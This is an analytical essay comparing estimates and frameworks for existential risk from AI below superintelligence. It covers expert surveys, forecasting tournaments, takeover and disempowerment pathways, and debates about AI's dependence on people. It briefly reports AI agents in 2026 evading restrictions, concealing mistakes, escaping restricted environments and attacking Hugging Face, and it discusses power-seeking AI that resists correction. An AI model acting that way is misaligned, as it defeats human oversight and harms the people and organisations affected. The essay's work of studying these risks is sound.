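The 2026 edition appeared in February, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Scribner lists abilities that would have to improve greatly before people could lose control of AI, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The agents of 2026 sometimes evaded restrictions and concealed mistakes, but OpenAI could still stop their training. So the conclusion about loss of control still seems right, though by a smaller margin than in February.

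### Direct estimates of extinction

The 2025 panel didn't estimate the chance of extinction separately, but other groups have. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, assessed threats to humanity. Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament's estimate of roughly a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, which was the specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was about 0.4%.

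Discussion doesn't always bring such groups closer together. In a project Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2025, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks examining each other's arguments. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, while the sceptics put it at about 0.1%.

In September 2026, a much higher estimate for a much shorter period drew wide attention. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was first author on *Sleeper Agents*, as saying there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade. He was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic to warn about the danger. Hubinger added that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for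 superintelligence.

Hubinger worries mainly about superintelligence, which he thinks could arise when AI builds smarter versions of itself. He was less worried about the AI of 2026, and the British radio station Gaydio quotes his remark that "the risk from present models is low".

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives similar figures from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, and from Amodei.

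| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 panel, on dangerous capabilities | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| AI specialists in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.4% |
| Worried group in Rosenberg's project | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
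| Sceptics in Rosenberg's project | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.1% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | About 2036 | More than 10% |
| Hinton | Extinction | None given | 10% to 20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation comes from people answering different questions. The 2025 panel's threshold for a catastrophe was one million deaths, while the forecasting tournaments used about 800 million. Saeri and colleagues report that the tournaments' estimates for a catastrophe of that size by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's estimate of 21.5% is at least 60 times as high, but the estimates are compatible because a disaster that kills a million people should be far more likely than one that kills 800 million. Amodei's "really, really badly" is vaguer and could include outcomes from which humanity recovers.

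The estimates also cover different periods. If the tournament specialists' 3% were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, only about 0.4% would fall in any one decade. Hubinger's 10% for a single decade is more than 25 times higher. An even spread is unrealistic, because the risk might be concentrated in the years when AI first becomes extremely capable, but the comparison shows that the two estimates are much further apart than they look.

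Some warnings are conditional. Axios quotes Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as expecting people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment. The quote doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build it.

The results also depend heavily on who is asked. People who already worry about AI are more likely to specialise in its risks and to answer surveys about them. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but on questions that were settled within a few years, and they may know less about the technology. Employees of AI developers see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their views seriously, but critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. Those motives don't easily explain why Coxon gave up his job to criticise the companies.

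None of these estimates isolates the risk from AI short of superintelligence. Let S mean that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years. Then

P(extinction) = P(S) × P(extinction if S) + P(no S) × P(extinction if no S)

Suppose a researcher thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving and would then have a 20% chance of killing everyone. The extinction risk from superintelligence is then 10%. If weaker AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction when superintelligence doesn't arrive, the total risk is 10.05%. If that chance is 1%, the total is 10.5%. The researcher would probably say "about 10%" in both cases, although the risk from weaker AI is ten times higher in the second. This invented example shows why Hubinger's estimate can't be used as evidence about weaker systems.

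The 2025 panel comes closest to isolating existential risk from AI short of superintelligence, because its deadline was near and most of the risks it rated don't depend on superintelligence. But it defined catastrophe much too broadly to measure existential risk. A more useful survey would ask how likely extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment each are by a given date if nobody has built superintelligence by then.

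### Whether to rely on such numbers

Scribner quotes Hinton as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Vermeer likewise doubts whether such forecasts are much use to policymakers, and RAND's 2024 assessment also uses the label "deeply uncertain".

A larger panel would give a more precise average, but it would not correct any mistaken assumption that most of its members shared. Saeri and colleagues also point out that their experts had no track record as forecasters, and that small changes to the severity scale could have moved some risks above or below 10%.

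They still think the figures justify action, because many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. They cite guidelines for American dams, among others. The comparison is imperfect, since engineers can learn how often dams fail from past failures, while the AI figures are opinions about events that mostly haven't happened. But governments can't wait for a record of AI catastrophes before deciding what to do, and a government that does nothing is also acting on a guess about the risk.

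Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, shows how even a rough probability can inform a decision. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician, joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute that Tsimerman founded, although he wasn't sure how worried to be. He argues that mathematicians should try to help even if they can reduce the probability of extinction by only 0.1 percentage points, because with a population of about 8.2 billion the expected number of lives saved would be

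8,200,000,000 × 0.001 = 8.2 million

The multiplication is easy, but it's much harder to know whether a particular piece of research would reduce the risk by 0.1 points, a millionth of that, or not at all. If nobody checks whether a project works, a large enough number of lives at stake can make almost any project look worthwhile.

The disagreement between experts matters for some decisions but not others. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. Counting only people alive today, it would save an expected 82 million lives if the risk is 10%, as Hubinger's estimate suggests, but about 3.3 million if the risk is 0.4%, as the superforecasters thought. If the measure were better security at AI companies, it would be worth billions of dollars at either estimate. But if it were a long halt to AI development that led to 20 million deaths by delaying new medicines, it would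 be worthwhile only at the higher estimate. At 0.4%, the halt would cause about six times as many deaths as it was expected to prevent.

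## How assumptions about capability and deployment change the conclusions

The table compares what the nine analyses assume and conclude.

| Analysis | Outcome counted | Capability assumed | Deployment assumed | Pathway judged most serious | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Extinction or the end of civilisation | Every level, from narrow tools to superintelligence | Varies; a virus needs dangerous machines on the internet | A struggle for power by young, self-improving AI | None |
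| Hendrycks and colleagues | Extinction or permanent dystopia, plus lesser catastrophes | From the models of 2023 to AI that does almost all work better than people | Rushed releases; weapons that retaliate automatically | The AI race | None |
| Critch and Tsimerman | The killing of all or nearly all humans | Mostly AI that can run industries and armies | Drones that fire without approval; robots that supply themselves | None singled out | None |
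| RAND | Extinction only | No fixed level, but enough to meet four requirements | Control of weapons or factories; robots that maintain the AI | Industrial gases far stronger than carbon dioxide | None |
| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment that amounts to an existential catastrophe | Better than the best humans at some powerful tasks, with planning and strategic awareness | Wide use of such systems | Power-seeking AI, the only one examined | About 5% by 2070, later more than 10% |
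| Martin; Davidson and colleagues | Existential catastrophe; seizure of power by a small group | AI that matches experts at dangerous tasks | Armies and governments that rely on AI | War (Martin); coups (Davidson) | None |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen; Kasirzadeh | Existential catastrophe, including collapse | Existing software; more advanced assistants and agents | AI in almost every part of life | Tensions between countries, tentatively; harms that add up | None |
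| Kulveit and colleagues | Permanent loss of human influence | AI that does most work cheaply and well enough | Competition replaces people, and no rule stops it for long | Losses in the economy, culture and state that reinforce one another | None of their own |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Whatever each expert expected by 2030 | No new safeguards | Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% by 2030 |

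Readers can't compare the two probabilities. Carlsmith's covers the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, while the expert panel's also covers a very expensive cyberattack.

### How the choice of outcome changes the answer

Suppose someone thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, a 2% chance of causing an irreversible collapse and a 5% chance of causing permanent disempowerment. If they count only extinction, they will put the existential risk at 1%. If they count all three, the same beliefs imply a risk between 5% and 8%, depending on how likely the outcomes are to happen together.

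Definitions of existential catastrophe differ even among people who include outcomes other than extinction. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include a loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. But they exclude a world in which AI has political control and leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, such a government would count as disempowerment if it were permanent. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter definition makes doom less probable.

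Counting more outcomes as existential catastrophes also lowers how capable AI must be to cause one, as comparing RAND's test with the analysis of coups shows. To keep running after killing everyone, an AI system would have to replace the workers in every power station, mine and chip factory it relied on. An AI system that served a dictator would have to replace only soldiers, police officers and officials, because everyone else could go on working. But a coup is an existential catastrophe only if the dictatorship never ends, and the wider definition doesn't make that any easier to prove.

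Killing the last survivors is much harder than killing most people. A disaster that left eight million people alive would meet Critch and Tsimerman's definition of omnicide. RAND's standard requires that too few people survive to revive the species, so an attacker would also have to find and kill more than 99.9% of those eight million.

RAND's scenario with industrial gases is the exception, since a country might carry it out without AI. Causing extinction therefore requires a great deal, but AI might supply only a small part of what is needed.

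### Weaker AI gives people more chances to respond

The AI systems Carlsmith describes would resist correction. The recommendation software that worries Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen doesn't hide or copy itself, and a government that fails to regulate it this year can try again next year. Such software could help cause an existential catastrophe only if governments, companies and voters kept failing to correct it.

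If people have a 50% chance of fixing a problem each time they try, and they get ten independent tries, the chance that they fail every time is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

If each attempt to prevent a catastrophe has a 50% chance of failing, a powerful system that gives people only one try leaves a 50% chance of failure. With ten tries, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.1% if the failures are independent. But the failures may have a common cause, such as an industry that blocks every attempt at regulation, and then the chance of failing all ten times could also be close to 50%. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on such a common cause, because they expect companies to use their growing economic power to weaken the laws that would restrain them.

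People who wait can also lose the chance to act later. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may come to depend so heavily on its AI that it has no workable way to operate without it.

A war started by automated retaliation doesn't fit the pattern, because even simple software could leave people only minutes to respond. The best opportunity to prevent such a war comes earlier, when governments decide whether drones may fire without human approval.

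### Changing one assumption at a time

Each column below changes a single assumption and leaves the others alone. The entries are rough judgements.

| Pathway | Only extinction counts | AI stays as capable as it was in late 2026 | A person must approve every high-stakes action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer virus with AI abilities | Very unlikely | Serious damage still possible | Little change, because attackers ignore the rule |
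| War through automated retaliation | Unlikely, even with nuclear weapons | Still possible | Much less likely, though people can still choose war |
| Deliberate pandemic | Unresolved | Somewhat likelier than without AI | Little change, because attackers ignore the rule |
| Takeover by power-seeking AI | Unlikely until AI can survive without people | Very unlikely | Harder, if reviewers understand what they approve |
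| AI-enabled coup | Very unlikely, because dictators want subjects | Unlikely, because AI can't yet replace an army | Little change if the plotter gives the approval |
| Accumulated harms | Very unlikely | Still a risk factor | Little change, because most of the actions look minor |
| Gradual disempowerment | Only in its most extreme form | Unlikely, because AI can't yet do most work | Avoidable for as long as the rule lasts |

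Every conclusion in the table is weaker if only extinction counts, so someone who cares only about extinction can reasonably worry much less about AI short of superintelligence than someone who also cares who governs the survivors.

If AI stopped improving, most of the remaining dangers would involve people using AI to do harm. Nearly all the pathways in which people lose control to AI, or to a dictator using AI, require more capable systems than those of 2026.

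Human approval is most useful against harms that nobody in authority wants. It could stop a false alarm from starting a war, but it wouldn't restrain a terrorist, and a president planning a coup would approve the plan. So a single rule about keeping people in charge of AI can't deal with all seven pathways.

### Two attempts to make the assumptions explicit

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six commonly discussed risks using seven questions:

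- Does anyone intend the harm?
- Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful?
- Do people cause the harm, or does AI?
- Does it come from one agent or from several interacting?
- Does it develop in a straight line or through feedback?
- Does it affect only those involved, or outsiders too?
- Is it a direct effect or a later consequence of one?

Chin then traces an example of each risk from a hazard to a harm.

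| Risk | Hazard | Event | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A model that can help to make them | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattack | A model that can hack | Someone carries out an attack | Damage to infrastructure, supply chains or peace |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | The AI creates bioweapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
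| Gradual loss of control | AI with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental damage | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Conflict between countries | Unstable international relations | Almost any trigger | War |

Sudden loss of control is the only example that starts with superintelligence and the only one that ends in extinction. In the last two rows, the hazard isn't an AI capability. These examples fit the pattern in the nine analyses but are weak independent evidence for it, because Chin chose one example for each risk and based the extinction example on a work of fiction. Chin also gives no probabilities, and notes that people who argue for a sudden takeover usually don't explain how it would physically happen.

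The categories are less precise than they look. Chin classes the harm from data centres' emissions as "externalized" and the harm from biological weapons as "internalized", meaning that it mostly affects those directly involved. But most victims of a pandemic caused by such a weapon would have had nothing to do with the attack.

The approach is more useful for deciding where to intervene. Developers can refuse to build a superintelligence, so Chin places most of the safeguards against sudden loss of control before the system exists. Customers want general capabilities from AI, so the safeguards against gradual loss of control have to come later, such as ensuring that people without jobs can still afford what they need.

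Sienicki and Sienicki say every kind of pathway depends on capability, access to the outside world and weak safeguards. For misuse, they add only a harmful purpose, since the user can supply the planning and persistence. For a catastrophe that AI causes on its own, they add misalignment, autonomy, the ability to keep running and the skill to deal with opponents. This supports the idea that AI needs fewer abilities when people do part of the work.

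Sienicki and Sienicki don't treat these lists as strict requirements. Multiplying the factors together would give a risk of zero whenever any factor was zero, but a single action could do lasting damage even if the system then stopped running. They assign no weights or scales to the factors, so readers can't use their framework to tell which pathway is most likely.

They also keep prevention separate from recovery. This matters because a measure can reduce the total risk and still make the average catastrophe harder to recover from. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a worldwide blackout, which humanity would recover from 99% of the time, and a 2% chance of an engineered pandemic, which it would recover from 80% of the time. If the two never happen together, the existential risk is

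8% × 1% + 2% × 20% = 0.48%

Power grids that prevented every blackout would reduce the risk to 0.4%. But the chance of recovering from a catastrophe, if one happened, would fall from about 95% to 80%, because only pandemics would be left, and they are harder to recover from than blackouts. An analyst who looked only at the chance of recovery would wrongly conclude that the better grids had made the world more dangerous.

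### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

These frameworks show where people could disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studied actual disagreements, using language models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. It compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and in 82% of the pairs the two conclusions were incompatible.

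They then looked for the root of each disagreement.

| Type of claim | Share of all claims in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, including personal AI assistants that filter out manipulation. Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance, and that permanent control would require software that stayed free of errors for a century or more.

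The guests on one technology podcast aren't a fair sample of everyone with a view on AI, and speakers often leave their values unstated, so the language models had to infer many of them. But a separate project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

### Is superintelligence the decisive danger?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky founded, focuses on superintelligence. In *The Problem* (2024), it predicts that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

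MIRI's best reason for focusing on superintelligence is that AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and a company can enlarge an AI system by adding computers. Within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the best. If AI improves that quickly in general, much more dangerous systems will soon follow the weaker ones.

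Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear result, while nobody can practise running an economy or fighting a war that way. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objects that MIRI's overall case relies on very fast progress beyond human level.

The risk from weaker AI depends heavily on how long the stage before superintelligence lasts. If weaker AI had a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe each year, the risk would be about 0.3% over three years but about 3% over 30. MIRI expects a far greater risk than that from superintelligence, but even if it is right, it could be wrong to neglect the risk from weaker AI.

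Cappelen and colleagues add that very large numbers of AI systems could make up for a lack of superintelligence. They imagine millions of human-level systems controlling weapons and large parts of the economy, and competing strategically with people. This argument, which resembles Karnofsky's, requires less capable AI but assumes that people would hand over control of the economy and the weapons.

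Sienicki and Sienicki also reject the claim that only superintelligence is dangerous, because a limited system can do serious harm if people rely on it widely enough. But they say this doesn't prove that moderately capable AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Anyone arguing that it could must still explain why the damage would be permanent, and most of the nine analyses are weak on this point.

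### Can AI destroy the people who maintain it?

Other critics think AI can't cause extinction, because it depends on people. *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023) argues that a mind needs a body, that people maintain the machines AI runs on, and that only evolution has ever produced bodies that sustain themselves.

AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that a transformative AI (TAI) that killed everyone would be staking its own survival on skills it had never tested. The specialised chips that AI runs on last only about five to seven years, and much of the knowledge needed to make new ones exists only in engineers' heads. If the AI first tested its skills by running its own chip factories and power grid, people would be much more likely to notice.

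This is a strong argument against a sudden attack by an AI system with long-term goals. It doesn't apply to a system that doesn't care whether it survives, or to one following a terrorist's orders. AI Impacts accepts that an AI system might commit a kind of murder-suicide.

The argument also weakens if robots learn to do the maintenance. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses "self-sufficient" to describe AI that could keep running and multiplying without any people. She wrote in January 2026 that such AI was more likely than not within ten years. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years.

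Cotra and Lee disagree partly about how many robots the AI would need. Cotra thinks millions might be enough, while Lee talks of 100 million to a billion. If manufacturers made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have made five million after about nine years and 100 million after more than 13. Lee also doubts that robots will soon match human hands or work for years without expensive repairs, and he expects production to grow slowly even after someone has a good prototype. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is that robots have bad "brains", which better AI could fix.

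Neither forecast rules out disempowerment before then. Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a society much earlier by instructing people who wear cameras and earpieces to do the physical work, but he thinks this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over and stay in control while it still needed people for important physical tasks, just as a government can rule while depending on its farmers and electricians.

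### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In September 2026, after several AI company leaders called for a slowdown, Lennard (2026) described existential warnings as "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She pointed out that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball similarly argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else.

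A company's motive for repeating a claim doesn't show whether the claim is true. Ball also notes that Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings years ago.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that the evidence doesn't support warnings of existential risk. He writes that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or uncontrollable misalignment in AI by November 2025. He also shows that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose.

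The test scores are poor evidence of a slowdown, because a model that already answers about 90% of the questions correctly can't gain another 16 points. Some of El Louadi's other evidence is also out of date. In 2026 AI agents did a growing share of AI research, and some broke out of restricted environments or hid their mistakes. These agents were still a long way from a takeover, so he is right that nobody has observed the full chain of events that leads to extinction.

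Cappelen and colleagues offer a different reply to sceptics, which is to ask how they expect humanity to survive. Their four answers are that science never produces extremely powerful AI, that humanity bans it, that its goals keep it from destroying people, or that people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each of these had a 50% chance of working after the others had failed, the remaining risk would be

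0.5⁴ ≈ 6%

To estimate the risk at 1%, a sceptic would need about 68% confidence in each of the four routes to survival. This calculation is useful for exposing hidden optimism, but it has the same weakness as Carlsmith's multiplication. Adding a fifth route would lower the estimate even without any new evidence about AI.

The complaint that existential risk distracts from present problems is strongest against people who think only about superintelligence. El Louadi wants governments to concentrate on job losses, bias and the concentration of power. Kulveit and colleagues' pathway also begins with people losing their jobs, and Davidson and colleagues' begins with a few people controlling the best AI. A government that dealt with job losses and the concentration of power now would therefore also reduce existential risk from AI short of superintelligence.

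Some measures do force a choice, such as restricting the best models to a few companies. El Louadi warns that the largest companies can present themselves as the only ones able to make AI safe, and so escape rules on competition and privacy.

Researchers could test whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms, for example by giving people an article about extinction and then asking how much they worry about surveillance. El Louadi says that such talk diverts money and political attention, but he doesn't measure how much. The rest of the dispute is about values, since people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about how much a government should spend to reduce a small chance of permanent catastrophe when some people are already losing their jobs to AI.
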